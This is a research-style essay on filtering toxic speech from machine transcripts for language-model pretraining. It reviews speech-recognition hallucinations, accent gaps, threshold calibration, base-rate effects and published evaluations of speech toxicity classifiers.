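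The gap isn't clearly closing for other accents either. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people speaking English as a second language. In each set, they compared a mainstream accent with the accent that had the most errors. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two sets, and one new release did 65 points worse than its predecessor on one accent. Developers can't assume a newer recognizer will be better for every group of speakers.

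### Sentences that nobody said

Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that no one said. In the spring of 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through it for *Careless Whisper* (2024). The clips came from nearly 40 hours of interviews, many with people who had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. About 1.4 percent of the transcripts contained an invented passage.

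Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something harmful, and 19 percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or demographic stereotypes. At these rates, an hour of audio would produce slightly less than one invented passage that was violent, sexual or stereotyping. One speaker described a father who climbs a tree to rescue a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly and then added, "The others sat next to her and fondled her." A toxicity classifier would be right to flag such a passage, but a harmless recording would still be lost.

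Long pauses raised the risk, probably because Whisper transcribed background noise as words. Whisper invented text in 1.7 percent of clips from speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and in 1.2 percent of clips from other speakers. By December 2023, after an update, only 12 of the 187 clips that had produced inventions still did. Recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced none on the same clips. That comparison favors them, because Koenecke and colleagues had picked the clips for Whisper's failures and might have missed clips on which only a rival failed.

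Whisper still invents text when a clip contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3 percent of such clips. On a different set of clips without speech, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured a rate of 86.88 percent, which they cut to 27.33 percent by adjusting the network's internal signals. Much of the invented text is harmless filler such as "thanks for watching". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most common inventions so that developers can delete them, but such a list won't catch a one-off sentence about fondling.

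Invented words also appear during speech. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 added extra words to Indian-accented English at a rate of 9.6 percent, about ten times its rate for US accents. Most were repeated phrases or small grammatical words, but about one in eleven changed the meaning, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The five recognizers built around a pretrained language model all stayed below 3.1 percent on the same recordings. Switching to one of those would probably help more than switching to a relative of Whisper. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that models such as Distil-Whisper were trained on Whisper's transcripts and can inherit its defects.

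A rate per clip also understates how many recordings are affected. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations contained an invented sentence.

### Toxic words that go missing

Some transcripts omit swearing by design. YouTube's automatic captions replace "potentially inappropriate" words with a blank between square brackets unless the video's owner turns the setting off, according to the help page *Use automatic captioning*. The stated purpose is to keep mistranscribed obscenities out of captions, but the setting also removes obscenities the speaker actually said. A word list would miss these, and a classifier would have to judge an insult without the insulting word. The Common Pile avoided this problem by running Whisper on the audio instead of downloading captions.

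Masking may explain part of the gap between YouTube's and Amazon's transcripts of children's videos. YouTube had only a quarter fewer transcripts with a word from the long list, but 93 percent fewer uses of the 16 worst words, which a mask would target. This is a guess, since those words still appeared 57 times in YouTube's transcripts and the masking setting may not have applied to captions collected then.

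Recognizers also lose words by accident. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested live dictation and found that four current systems left out 26 to 32 percent of whispered words, though the test had only 16 whispered clips. The paper traced some of the loss to a program that runs before the recognizer and discards audio that doesn't seem to contain speech. Relaxing that program's settings cut the share of words one system left out from 32.2 to 5.7 percent.

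Skipping apparent silence when transcribing podcasts can keep Whisper from adding sentences nobody spoke, but a strict setting may also discard a muttered threat or a whispered slur. The filter would then pass the transcript as clean. This matters less for pretraining than for moderation, because a model can't learn a slur from a transcript that doesn't contain it.

### Missing punctuation and merged speakers

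A transcript can mislead a classifier even when every word is correct. In an invented example, a radio host asks, "Who do people blame? Immigrants?" The guest answers, "Ruined this town? No, the mill closing did." Without punctuation or speaker labels, the transcript reads "who do people blame immigrants ruined this town no the mill closing did". It now contains the words "immigrants ruined this town", a claim neither person made. If a segment ends after "town", the classifier never receives the denial.

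How often this happens depends on the recognizer. *MERLOT* (2021), which describes a model trained on YouTube videos, reports that YouTube's transcripts had no punctuation or capital letters, so the team trained a language model to clean them up. According to Stanford University's *YouTube* guidance, automatic captions may still lack both. Whisper adds punctuation but doesn't label speakers. Amazon Transcribe can label them, so a developer using it could keep the labels in the text the classifier scores.

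YouTube now uses all capitals in some English captions to show intense speech. If capitals raise toxicity scores in captions, as they seemed to in the old books, shouted speech could score higher whether the speaker is threatening somebody or calling a horse race. No study seems to have tested this, or measured how much punctuation and speaker labels change toxicity scores on transcripts.

### Checking the transcripts

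The check that takes the least work is to run a second recognizer on only the segments that the filter flags, which would be 640 of the 10,000 segments in the made-up table earlier. If the first transcript contains an obscenity and the second has an ordinary word in the same place, the obscenity is suspect.

Two transcripts of the same video differ too often for disagreement alone to be useful. Ramesh and colleagues found that more than half of the distinct words appeared equally often in both transcripts for only about 42 percent of videos. The comparison should therefore focus on the words that raised the toxicity score. It works best with recognizers from different families, since two versions of Whisper could make the same mistake. Masked YouTube captions are useless for this comparison. Running the same recognizer twice can also catch some invented text. Koenecke and colleagues found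 invented text this way because Whisper often made up something different each time, but they would have missed any that was the same both times.

Many recognizers also give each word a confidence score. A low score on an obscenity is a good reason to listen to the clip, but a high score is poor evidence that the word was spoken. Amazon Transcribe gave high scores to many of the taboo words in its transcripts of the children's videos. That makes sense if the score partly reflects how well a word fits the patterns the recognizer has learned, since those patterns can cause the error.

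Someone has to listen to the audio to find recognition errors. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen flagged clips contain one, the true share is probably between 12 and 28 percent, which is precise enough to decide whether to change recognizers. Sampling separately by accent and type of recording would show whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Listening to a sample of unflagged clips is the only way to find toxic speech that the transcript has lost.

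The listener should record whether each error came from the transcript or the classifier, because a better speech recognizer fixes only transcript errors. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), correcting the transcripts barely changed how often classifiers wrongly flagged speech that mentioned groups of people.

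## Setting the threshold for long recordings

Even with a perfect transcript, the developer still has to choose a threshold. Most published thresholds come from short written text. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of captioned web images, used a Detoxify threshold of 0.1, chosen after spot-checking captions, because lower thresholds produced many more false positives. For *StreamingQA* (2022), a set of questions about news articles, two people judged 50 questions from each band of scores, starting with the highest. The team stopped removing questions once two bands in a row each had fewer than 30 percent toxic questions, which led to thresholds between 0.55 and 0.90, depending on the type of toxicity.

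Kandpal and colleagues applied the same toxicity threshold, 0.1, to the Common Pile's YouTube transcripts and to every written source they filtered for toxicity, from web pages to chat logs. They did vary other settings by source, such as minimum document length.

A threshold that works for image captions can fail for an hour of conversation. A caption might be ten words long, while the conversation is about 10,000. Toxic passages are rare in most recordings, so a larger share of the flags are wrong. The classifier also scores hundreds of passages in a long recording and can make a mistake on any of them.

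### Precision when toxic speech is rare

Suppose a developer has 10,000 segments from lectures and interviews, and 0.5 percent of them are toxic. Suppose also that the classifier catches 80 percent of the toxic segments and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

1. There are 50 toxic segments, and the classifier flags 40 of them.
2. There are 9,950 harmless segments, and the classifier flags 199 of them.
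3. That makes 239 flags, of which 40 are right, so the precision is about 17 percent.

On a test set in which 10 percent of the segments were toxic, the same classifier and threshold would have a precision of 82 percent.

Raising the threshold helps only if the toxic segments score higher than the harmless ones. To still catch 40 toxic segments and have half of its flags be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 40 harmless segments, a false positive rate of 0.4 percent. No threshold can achieve this if more than 40 harmless segments score as high as the toxic ones.

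### Correcting a score for a lower share of toxic text

A developer can also correct the classifier's scores. Suppose that 10 percent of a classifier's training comments were toxic and that its scores are accurate for comments like these, so half of those scoring 0.5 are toxic. The developer wants to use it on recordings in which 0.5 percent of segments are toxic. These figures are also illustrative.

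The correction uses odds, meaning the chance that a text is toxic divided by the chance that it is harmless:

corrected odds = original odds × (odds in the recordings ÷ odds in the comments)

1. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1.
2. The odds that a random comment is toxic are 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 1 to 9. For a random segment they are 0.005 ÷ 0.995, or 1 to 199.
3. The corrected odds are 1 × (1/199 ÷ 1/9), or about 0.045.
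4. Dividing 0.045 by 1.045 turns the odds back into a score of about 0.04.

Higher scores shrink as well:

| Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.29 |
| 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 |

A segment would therefore need an original score of about 0.96 to be more likely toxic than not. The correction keeps the scores in the same order, so it has the same effect as raising the threshold. A quoted insult and a real one that both scored 0.9 would both score 0.29 after the correction.

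The calculation assumes that toxic speech resembles toxic comments, that harmless speech resembles harmless comments, and that only their proportions can change. Speech breaks this assumption, because harmless conversation probably contains more affectionate swearing and retold arguments than harmless comments do.

In the example, a score of 0.5 means the segment's wording is nine times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If harmless speakers use that wording three times as often as harmless commenters do, and nothing else changes, the ratio falls from nine to three. The right score is then about 0.015, so even the corrected score of 0.04 is nearly three times what it should be. The score can also be too low, because a threat made in polite words may look nothing like a toxic comment.

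Many classifiers' scores are also not accurate probabilities. *Dolma*'s two filters gave web sentences scores that clustered near 0 and 1, which may mean the filters are overconfident. A developer would have to check the scores against labeled segments before correcting them.

### How mistakes add up over an hour

Suppose, again for illustration, that an hour of harmless speech is split into 200 segments of 18 seconds each, that the classifier has a false positive rate of 1 percent per segment, and that its errors are independent across segments. The chance that it flags nothing is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, so about 87 percent of such recordings would have at least one flag.

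If the developer removes every recording with even one flagged segment, that removes most of the harmless ones. A more lenient rule removes a recording only if the classifier flags at least 5 percent of its segments, which here means 10 of the 200. Harmless recordings average two false flags, so very few reach ten.

Now suppose that another group of speakers has a false positive rate of 2 percent, perhaps because the classifier scores their dialect too high. Out of 100,000 harmless recordings from each group, the two rules would remove:

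| Rule | Group with a 1% rate | Group with a 2% rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any flag | 86,600 | 98,200 | 1.1 |
| Remove if 5% of segments have flags | 4 | 750 | About 190 |

The 5 percent rule removes far fewer recordings from both groups, and the difference between their removal rates shrinks from about 12 percentage points to less than 1. But under this rule, the second group's recordings are about 190 times as likely to be removed as the first group's. The any-flag rule has a smaller relative gap only because it removes nearly all recordings from both groups. A developer could make either rule look fair by reporting just one of these comparisons.

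In real speech, false positives come in clusters. A true-crime podcast may set off the classifier again and again, and a gardening podcast may never do so. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 1 percent, but nine in ten recordings have a rate of 0.1 percent and the rest, the difficult ones, have a rate of 9.1 percent:

| Harmless recordings removed | Mistakes spread evenly | Mistakes clustered |
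|---|---|---|
| On any flag | 87% | 26% |
| If 5% of segments have flags | 0.004% | 10% |

With clustering, the any-flag rule removes far fewer recordings than it otherwise would, and the 5 percent rule removes far more. Nearly all the recordings removed by the 5 percent rule are difficult ones, so the corpus would lose almost all its true crime recordings but very few about gardening.

Clustering also changes the gap between groups. If the second group's higher rate came from having twice as many difficult recordings, the 5 percent rule would remove about twice as many of its recordings, not 190 times as many. Developers therefore can't work out their losses from an average false positive rate and have to count the recordings each rule would remove from their own collection.

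The any-flag rule is also more likely to count a document as toxic the longer it is. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used the rule to measure toxicity in web pages, not to remove it, and counted a page as toxic if a classifier flagged any sentence in it. This counted 5.75 percent of the pages in C4. If flags were spread evenly, the same rule would count 83 percent of documents thirty times as long, even if their sentences were no more toxic.

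### What happened with real speech

Two studies of machine transcripts used nearly the same threshold and then had people check the flagged passages. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (Rizwan, Deb et al., 2025) used Whisper to transcribe 12,322 episodes of 52 American political podcasts, and another program to tell the speakers apart. It split each speaker's turn into 17-second chunks, the median length of a turn, and scored each chunk with Perspective.

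They then joined up to four chunks into a segment of about a minute and gave it the score of its highest-scoring chunk, which applies the any-flag rule on a small scale. A segment of four harmless chunks is nearly four times as likely to be falsely flagged as a single harmless chunk is. They took the threshold of 0.7 from Perspective's guidance on supporting human moderators.

Rizwan and colleagues found 15,758 segments that scored 0.7 or higher. They don't give the total number of segments, but their average episode lengths imply about 10,800 hours of audio, or about three flagged segments every two hours. These segments came from 4,528 episodes. If this had been a filter for pretraining data, dropping every episode with a flagged segment would have removed 37 percent of the episodes, while cutting only the flagged segments would probably have removed less than 3 percent of the talk.

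The flags were heavily clustered. The share of episodes with a flag ranged from 6 percent for several shows to 100 percent for one. If the flags had been scattered at random, about 72 percent of episodes would have had at least one, nearly twice the actual share. Some of this clustering must come from real differences in how the hosts talk, so these figures don't measure how clustered the mistakes were.

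Two annotators read 100 flagged segments chosen at random from right-leaning shows and judged 86 to be toxic, vulgar or attacking. This precision is far higher than the 17 percent in the worked example, probably because these podcasts contain many real insults. The test was also lenient, because it counted vulgarity and the annotators worked from the transcript, where a joke or a recognition error could look like abuse. Two versions of Detoxify agreed with about 93 percent of the flags, but this is weak support because Detoxify was also trained on Jigsaw's comments.

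If 14 percent of the flags across all the shows were wrong, the false positive rate was at most about 0.4 percent. Even a rate that low would not guarantee good precision elsewhere. If one segment in a thousand were toxic in a set of lectures, and a classifier with that rate caught 80 percent of the toxic segments, about 17 percent of its flags would be correct.

The other study had much worse precision. In *ToxicTone*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected Mandarin recordings from the web, transcribed them and cut them into clips of 2 to 10 seconds. A classifier based on a Chinese version of BERT scored the transcripts, and the team kept only clips that scored above 0.75, which left 52,000 of the 770,000 clips, or about 7 percent. The team then used a word list to find about 600 more, because the classifier rarely caught explicit sexual language.

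Eleven native speakers then labeled the clips. At least four judged each clip, and another annotator settled ties. They confirmed 16,727 of the 52,062 clips as toxic, or about 32 percent. Their definition of toxicity included sarcasm and a dismissive tone, so they would presumably have confirmed even fewer with a narrower one.

| | Political podcasts | Mandarin clips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Rizwan and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
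| Classifier | Perspective | Chinese BERT model |
| Text scored at once | 17 seconds | 2 to 10 seconds |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Share flagged | Under 3% (estimated) | About 7% |
| Flags that people confirmed | 86% of a sample of 100 | 32% |

The studies differ in too many ways to show why one had better precision, but a threshold of 0.7 or 0.75 is clearly not enough to predict precision by itself. Precision also varied within the Mandarin collection, where the classifier and threshold were the same throughout. Annotators confirmed about 50 percent of the gaming clips but only 23 percent of those about beauty and fashion. A single threshold for a whole corpus can therefore work much better for some kinds of recording than for others.

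Luo and colleagues were looking for toxic speech and had people to check the flagged clips, so low precision only meant more work for annotators. A developer who deleted every clip in the study's final collection would lose about 35,300 harmless clips to remove 16,700 toxic ones. Neither study had people check a random sample of unflagged speech, so nobody knows how much toxic speech the two thresholds missed.

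### Removing a whole recording or just a passage

Some developers remove the whole recording. Liu and Beigi (2024), in *Spontaneous Informal Speech Dataset for Punctuation Restoration*, built a 665-hour collection of podcasts to train programs that add punctuation. They ran Detoxify on subtitles that people had supplied and dropped any video that scored above a threshold. They set the threshold cautiously, accepting the loss of harmless videos because they could easily find more.

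That reasoning suits a small collection with a narrow purpose. A developer assembling a pretraining corpus may also be able to replace the lost hours, but replacing comedy with lectures would still be over-filtering. The score may not even describe the whole recording. Detoxify's models process at most 512 tokens at a time, so if Liu and Beigi ran it on each subtitle file in one piece, every podcast's score would reflect only the first two or three minutes.

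The *Dolma* team removed passages instead. It split web pages into sentences, scored each one and deleted only those above the threshold. It tried two very different thresholds:

| Threshold | Share of text removed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5 to 7.3% |
| 0.0004 | 29.1 to 34.9% |

The team chose a threshold of 0.4, mainly to keep enough text. Lowering it a thousandfold removed only about five times as much text, because few sentences had scores in the middle. Transcript scores may be distributed differently, so a developer should plot them before assuming that the exact threshold hardly matters.

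With passage removal, a false positive rate of 1 percent removes about 1 percent of the harmless talk, however long the recording is. A group with a 2 percent rate loses twice as large a share, so the relative gap in lost talk between the two groups is no wider than the relative gap in their false positive rates.

The drawback is that passages depend on each other. If the filter cuts the foreman's shouting from the union organizer's interview, the transcript may jump from "and then he said" to "so I walked out". If it cuts a hostile letter that a host read aloud, the transcript no longer shows what the guest is replying to. Without reliable sentence breaks, a developer would also have to cut by time or by speaker's turn, and could cut a sentence in half.

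Replacing a removed passage with a marker would at least show that something is missing. *Dolma* replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with markers on web pages that had five or fewer of them, and dropped pages that had more. A similar rule for transcripts could replace a few flagged segments and drop a recording only when many of its segments are flagged. The cutoff should be a share of segments, because long recordings would reach a fixed number more easily. The rule would still remove difficult recordings whose flags are mostly wrong, so someone should listen to a sample of the recordings over the cutoff before the developer drops them.

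Developers can also remove individual tokens. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of educational web pages and trained models on the rest, trying to preserve knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens reduced knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. Removing tokens could also reduce medical ability further. Their largest model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30.

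One of their methods seems especially suitable for quoted abuse. It keeps the filtered tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. A model could learn from the organizer's reply, with the foreman's insult as context, without being trained to produce the insult.

The evidence for this comes from written text about medicine and may not apply to toxic speech. Medical knowledge tends to come with medical words, but the words in an insult also appear in jokes, quotations and testimony. Rathi and Radford similarly note that training data without toxic text still contains the same words in other contexts. A token classifier that can't distinguish a quoted insult from a real one would make the same mistakes as a segment classifier, though each mistake would remove fewer words.

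## Testing for false positives on quotation, subject matter and group mentions

To learn which kinds of harmless speech a filter removes, researchers have to collect harmless recordings of one kind, such as people talking about their religion or reading a threat aloud, and count how many the filter flags. The filter's overall false positive rate doesn't show this. Researchers have run such tests on written comments for years, but rarely on speech. The main exception is *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*. Samuel Bell and eight colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested four filters on speech that mentions groups of people. A group mention is any reference to people by gender, sexuality, religion, race, disability or class, whether hostile or not.

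### Where the test clips came from

Toxic speech is rare, so annotators who label random recordings spend most of their time on harmless ones. To avoid this, Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *MuTox*, ran Detoxify on transcripts of speech from the web and from Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. They picked suspicious clips from across Detoxify's categories of toxicity, and clean ones that scored below 0.5 in every category. Professional annotators then judged 20,000 clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages.

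The annotators confirmed toxicity in 16 percent of the English clips and 19 percent of the Spanish ones. Those percentages depend on how many suspicious clips the team chose to include, so they don't measure how common toxicity is in ordinary speech.

Ghosh, Lepcha and colleagues (2021) also began with a text classifier when they built *DeToxy*, an older English collection. They kept whole speech datasets in which the classifier flagged at least 10 percent of the utterances. Three annotators then judged the utterances using both the audio and the transcript. The 11 datasets contain about 2.07 million utterances, and the annotators found 5,077 toxic ones, or about 0.25 percent.

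If that description of the screening is accurate, the text classifier flagged more than 200,000 utterances, and at most 2.5 percent of its flags were correct. But the 0.25 percent toxicity rate isn't a good estimate for ordinary talk, because the team had dropped the datasets with few flags, and three quarters of the remaining utterances came from Common Voice, whose volunteers mostly read prepared sentences. Researchers often use a smaller version, DeToxy-B, which is 25 percent toxic by design.

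### Four filters on 1,954 clips

Bell and colleagues relabeled 1,954 of MuTox's English and Spanish test clips. Three of them listened to each clip and recorded whether it was toxic and which groups it mentioned. They saw the transcript only after answering, and then corrected any errors in it. Each annotator reviewed the majority votes alone, and the three then discussed the disputed clips.

The definitions affect what the test measures. Profanity counted as toxic, so the test can't detect false positives on friendly swearing. A description of violence, as in a news report, counted as harmless. "She crossed the road" counted as a group mention because "she" refers to a woman. Many of the group mentions are therefore nothing like the words that mislead comment classifiers.

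The four filters differed in what they had learned from and what they received in the test:

- ETOX is a word list that covers 200 languages. It received the transcript.
- Detoxify's multilingual version learned from written comments, partly in machine translation. It also received the transcript.
- The transcript version of MuTox, a small neural network named after the collection, learned from labeled speech and text together but received only the transcript.
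- The audio version of MuTox had the same kind of training and received the recording as well.

The team set each network's threshold separately for English and Spanish, so that its precision on a set of validation clips matched the word list's. The paper plots most of the false positive rates without printing the values, but the directions are clear:

| Filter | False positive rate | When the clip mentions a group |
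|---|---|---|
| ETOX | High | Rises |
| Detoxify | Low | Falls |
| MuTox, transcript version | High | Rises |
| MuTox, audio version | Low | Falls |

Bell and colleagues conclude that audio helps. They suggest that a model trained on both speech and text relies on group words as clues when it has no audio. That fits the results for the two versions of MuTox. But Detoxify was trained and tested without audio, and its rate also fell when groups were mentioned. A filter that gets only transcripts can evidently avoid this bias, even if it was trained on online comments.

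Detoxify's low rate may be partly due to its training data, Civil Comments, which includes labels for group mentions that Jigsaw created to study this bias. The choice of clips may also have affected the result. The clean clips entered MuTox because Detoxify had scored them low, which lowers its measured rate. The suspicious clips that people later cleared were often Detoxify's mistakes, which raises it. Nobody can tell whether the low rate would hold on other speech without knowing how many clips were selected each way.

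The audio version of MuTox also did better on clips mentioning particular groups. The transcript version wrongly flagged clips mentioning women or Muslims more often than clips mentioning no group. The audio version wrongly flagged fewer clips about women and none about Muslims. Both versions had higher false positive rates on clips mentioning Black people than on clips mentioning no group, and higher still on clips mentioning white people, though the increase was smaller with audio. Some of these groups probably appear in very few clips. Bell and colleagues call their work exploratory and ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

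### Matching precision favors a filter that flags less

When two filters have the same precision, the one that catches fewer toxic clips must also make fewer false positives. Suppose that 170 of 1,000 clips are toxic and that both filters have a precision of 40 percent (the numbers are invented):

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic clips caught | 34 of 170 (20%) | 102 of 170 (60%) |
| Harmless clips flagged | 51 of 830 | 153 of 830 |
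| False positive rate | 6% | 18% |

Filter A is no better than Filter B at telling toxic speech from harmless speech. It has a third as many false positives because it flags a third as many clips.

The two versions of MuTox differ in much the same way. Costa-jussà and colleagues held precision at the word list's level, about 40 percent, and found that the audio version caught 23 percent of the toxic English clips while the transcript version caught 67 percent. In Spanish the figures were 32 and 74 percent. They also measured how often each filter would score a toxic clip above a harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold:

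| Filter | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| MuTox, audio version | 63% | 65% |
| MuTox, transcript version | 75% | 73% |
| Detoxify | 71% | 71% |

In the Bell study, too, the audio version had the worst F1 score of the four filters, so part of its low false positive rate must come from flagging so little.

A lower volume of flags doesn't fully explain the audio version's results. Its precision on the test clips was markedly higher than the transcript version's, despite the same tuning. Its false positive rate also moved in the opposite direction when clips mentioned groups, which fewer flags alone wouldn't cause. A fairer comparison would set the thresholds so that both versions catch the same share of toxic speech, then count the harmless clips each one flags. Bell and colleagues didn't report this comparison.

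### Correcting the transcripts barely helped

The annotators found errors in 21 percent of the machine transcripts. Bell and colleagues corrected the errors by hand and ran the three transcript-based filters again. Overall performance improved somewhat, but the false positive rate on clips with group mentions hardly changed. The filters wrongly flagged most of these clips even with accurate transcripts.

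The DeToxy experiments show a similar pattern with much worse transcripts. Their recognizers had average word error rates between 27 and 43 percent. Ghosh and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on human transcripts from DeToxy-B, then tested it on human and machine transcripts. They also tested it on a set of harmless utterances that each contained a term from Hatebase, a database of hate speech terms. The scores are F1, averaged over the toxic and harmless classes:

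| Training text | Test transcripts | Ordinary test | Harmless trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeToxy-B | Human | 0.934 | 0.492 |
| DeToxy-B | Machine (best of three) | 0.744 | 0.484 |
| Civil Comments | Human | 0.801 | 0.258 |
| Civil Comments | Machine (best of three) | 0.682 | 0.281 |

Machine transcripts greatly lowered the ordinary scores but made little difference on the trigger words, where the training text had a very large effect. On a set with no toxic utterances, a score of 0.258 would normally mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 65 percent of the utterances, and a score of 0.492 would mean about 3 percent.

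Those conversions are rough. An averaged score on an all-harmless set shouldn't fall between 0.5 and 1, yet Ghosh and colleagues report 0.54 for their best audio model, so the set or the calculation must differ from their description. Still, the gap between the two training sets is very large, which suggests that labeled speech transcripts can remove most of these false positives without audio.

The classifier trained on Civil Comments did badly here, while Detoxify, which learned partly from the same comments, did well in the Bell study. The thresholds may explain this. Bell and colleagues tuned Detoxify's threshold on speech, while the DeToxy classifier flagged anything it rated more likely toxic than not. The terms in Hatebase are also much more suggestive of toxicity than "she". For a developer with a filter trained on comments, the easiest thing to try is probably a new threshold chosen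 on labeled speech.

Recognition errors can still cause false positives. Correcting the false obscenities in the transcripts of children's videos, for example, would have removed the reason to flag them. The correction experiment covered only group mentions in two languages that recognizers handle well, and Bell and colleagues warn that better transcripts could matter more in other languages.

### Audio in other tests

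The Mandarin collection from the previous section allows a more direct test of whether audio reduces false positives. A text classifier had flagged nearly every clip in it, so nearly every harmless clip was already a false positive. Luo and colleagues trained new classifiers to sort the clips. Their published scores imply that a classifier using only transcripts wrongly flagged roughly 21 percent of the harmless test clips. Adding features for sound and emotion reduced this modestly, to roughly 16 percent, while the share of toxic clips caught rose from 59 to 63 percent.

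*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark for models that take audio, used MuTox as one of its tests of general-purpose models. In English, OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 70 percent of the clips correctly when it received the sound and 64 percent when it received a machine transcript. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 60 percent correctly from the sound.

All three scores are poor. If the benchmark's sample had MuTox's usual share of toxic clips, a program that always answered "not toxic" would have been right about 83 percent of the time. At that share, missed toxic clips can't account for all of GPT-4o's errors, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 16 percent of the harmless clips when given audio and at least 23 percent when given transcripts. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

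Some audio classifiers are a poor fit for pretraining data because they detect toxicity in the tone of voice. *Beyond Content* (Ba, Yi and colleagues, 2026) presents 32,561 real and synthetic clips, of which 6,728 count as toxic only because of how the speaker sounds. Sarcasm is one of the categories. A moderator of live voice chat might want to catch these clips. But transcripts don't record tone, so removing the clips from a language model's training data would discard harmless text for no benefit.

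In a test on DeToxy-B, their classifier caught 81 percent of the toxic clips, but its published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 36 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-4o with audio caught 49 percent of the toxic clips and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of the harmless ones. An audio-aware classifier can therefore have a higher false positive rate than a general-purpose model that also receives the audio, depending on what its makers trained it to find and where they set the threshold.

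Sound can also mislead a model about whether someone is joking. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) describes models that treated a drawn-out or playful delivery as a sign of sarcasm. Adding a transcript to the audio turned a further 1 to 12 percent of the samples into false positives, because the literal words seemed to clash with the voice. The paper tested sarcasm, not toxicity, but a developer who hopes to identify friendly insults from audio should first test the method on real conversations.

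### Clips that people found hard to judge

A false positive rate depends on people deciding which clips are harmless, and for speech they often disagree. In the first round of labeling, Bell and colleagues' three annotators all agreed about toxicity on only 66 percent of the clips. Two of the three agreed on another 32 percent, and each gave a different answer on the remaining 2 percent. Discussion settled most of the disputes, but in the end the annotators agreed that 40 clips were impossible to judge, and they could not reach a consensus on 8 more.

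Much of the trouble came from the length of the clips, which ran from 2 to 8 seconds and often began or ended in the middle of a thought. Costa-jussà and colleagues had chosen that range because annotators struggled to understand shorter clips and found longer ones too demanding. It is too short to establish who is speaking or whether they are quoting someone. These are some of the clips that caused debate:

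| Content of the clip | What was unclear | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Someone announces a talk and adds "You fuckers" | Whether it was a joke | Cannot say |
| "you just gotta stop being gay and God will be okay with you" | Whether this was the speaker's own view | Toxic |
| A speaker says that if he kills a man, the listeners will become servants | Whether he was reading or quoting | No consensus |
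| A speaker demands the wicked people of Gibeah, to kill them | Whether a Bible reading can be toxic | Toxic |

The third clip is almost certainly Goliath's challenge to the Israelites, from the first book of Samuel. The annotators recognized the fourth as a Bible passage but still labeled it toxic.

Because of that label, the test counts flagging the Gibeah verse as a correct detection and keeping it as an error. A developer who considers scripture readings harmless would count the results the other way around. Bell and colleagues noticed that many clips came from sermons or Bible readings, so labeling decisions like this one could affect the totals. The large share of religious speech also makes the results a weaker guide to how filters perform on sports podcasts or comedy.

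The word list and the transcript version of MuTox flagged some of the 48 unresolved clips, while Detoxify and the audio version of MuTox flagged none. Bell and colleagues count each of these flags as a false positive, although their annotators couldn't say whether the speech was toxic. A classifier that flagged none of the 48 clips could still have a true flag rate of up to about 6 percent.

Bell and colleagues recommend judging the audio before the transcript, since many unclear clips became clearer when the annotators returned to the recording. They also suggest using longer clips. A minute on either side of the flagged words would often be enough for a developer building a test set to recognize a sermon or a quotation.

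### Use and mention

Quotation is the clearest case in which harmless speech contains the same words as toxic speech. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. If a foreman used an insult in 1974 and a union organizer quotes him in an interview, the organizer only mentions the insult.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether classifiers can distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it. Working only with written text, they paired each hateful statement with an expert's reply challenging it. The replies often repeated part of the statement. For example, the reply to "Jews are born greedy" traced the charge to medieval stereotypes.

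| Classifier | Harmless replies flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are between 5 and 10 points, so the order of closely ranked classifiers is uncertain. But the two language models clearly missed less hate than ToxiGen's HateBERT and also appear to have flagged fewer replies. Training on adversarial text, at least of ToxiGen's kind, evidently didn't teach HateBERT to recognize a rebuttal.

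Gligorić and colleagues got a larger improvement by giving GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. On the replies, its false positive rate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80 to 78 percent. A developer with the budget to run a language model on segments flagged by a cheaper filter could use the same approach on transcripts, although this experiment didn't include transcripts.

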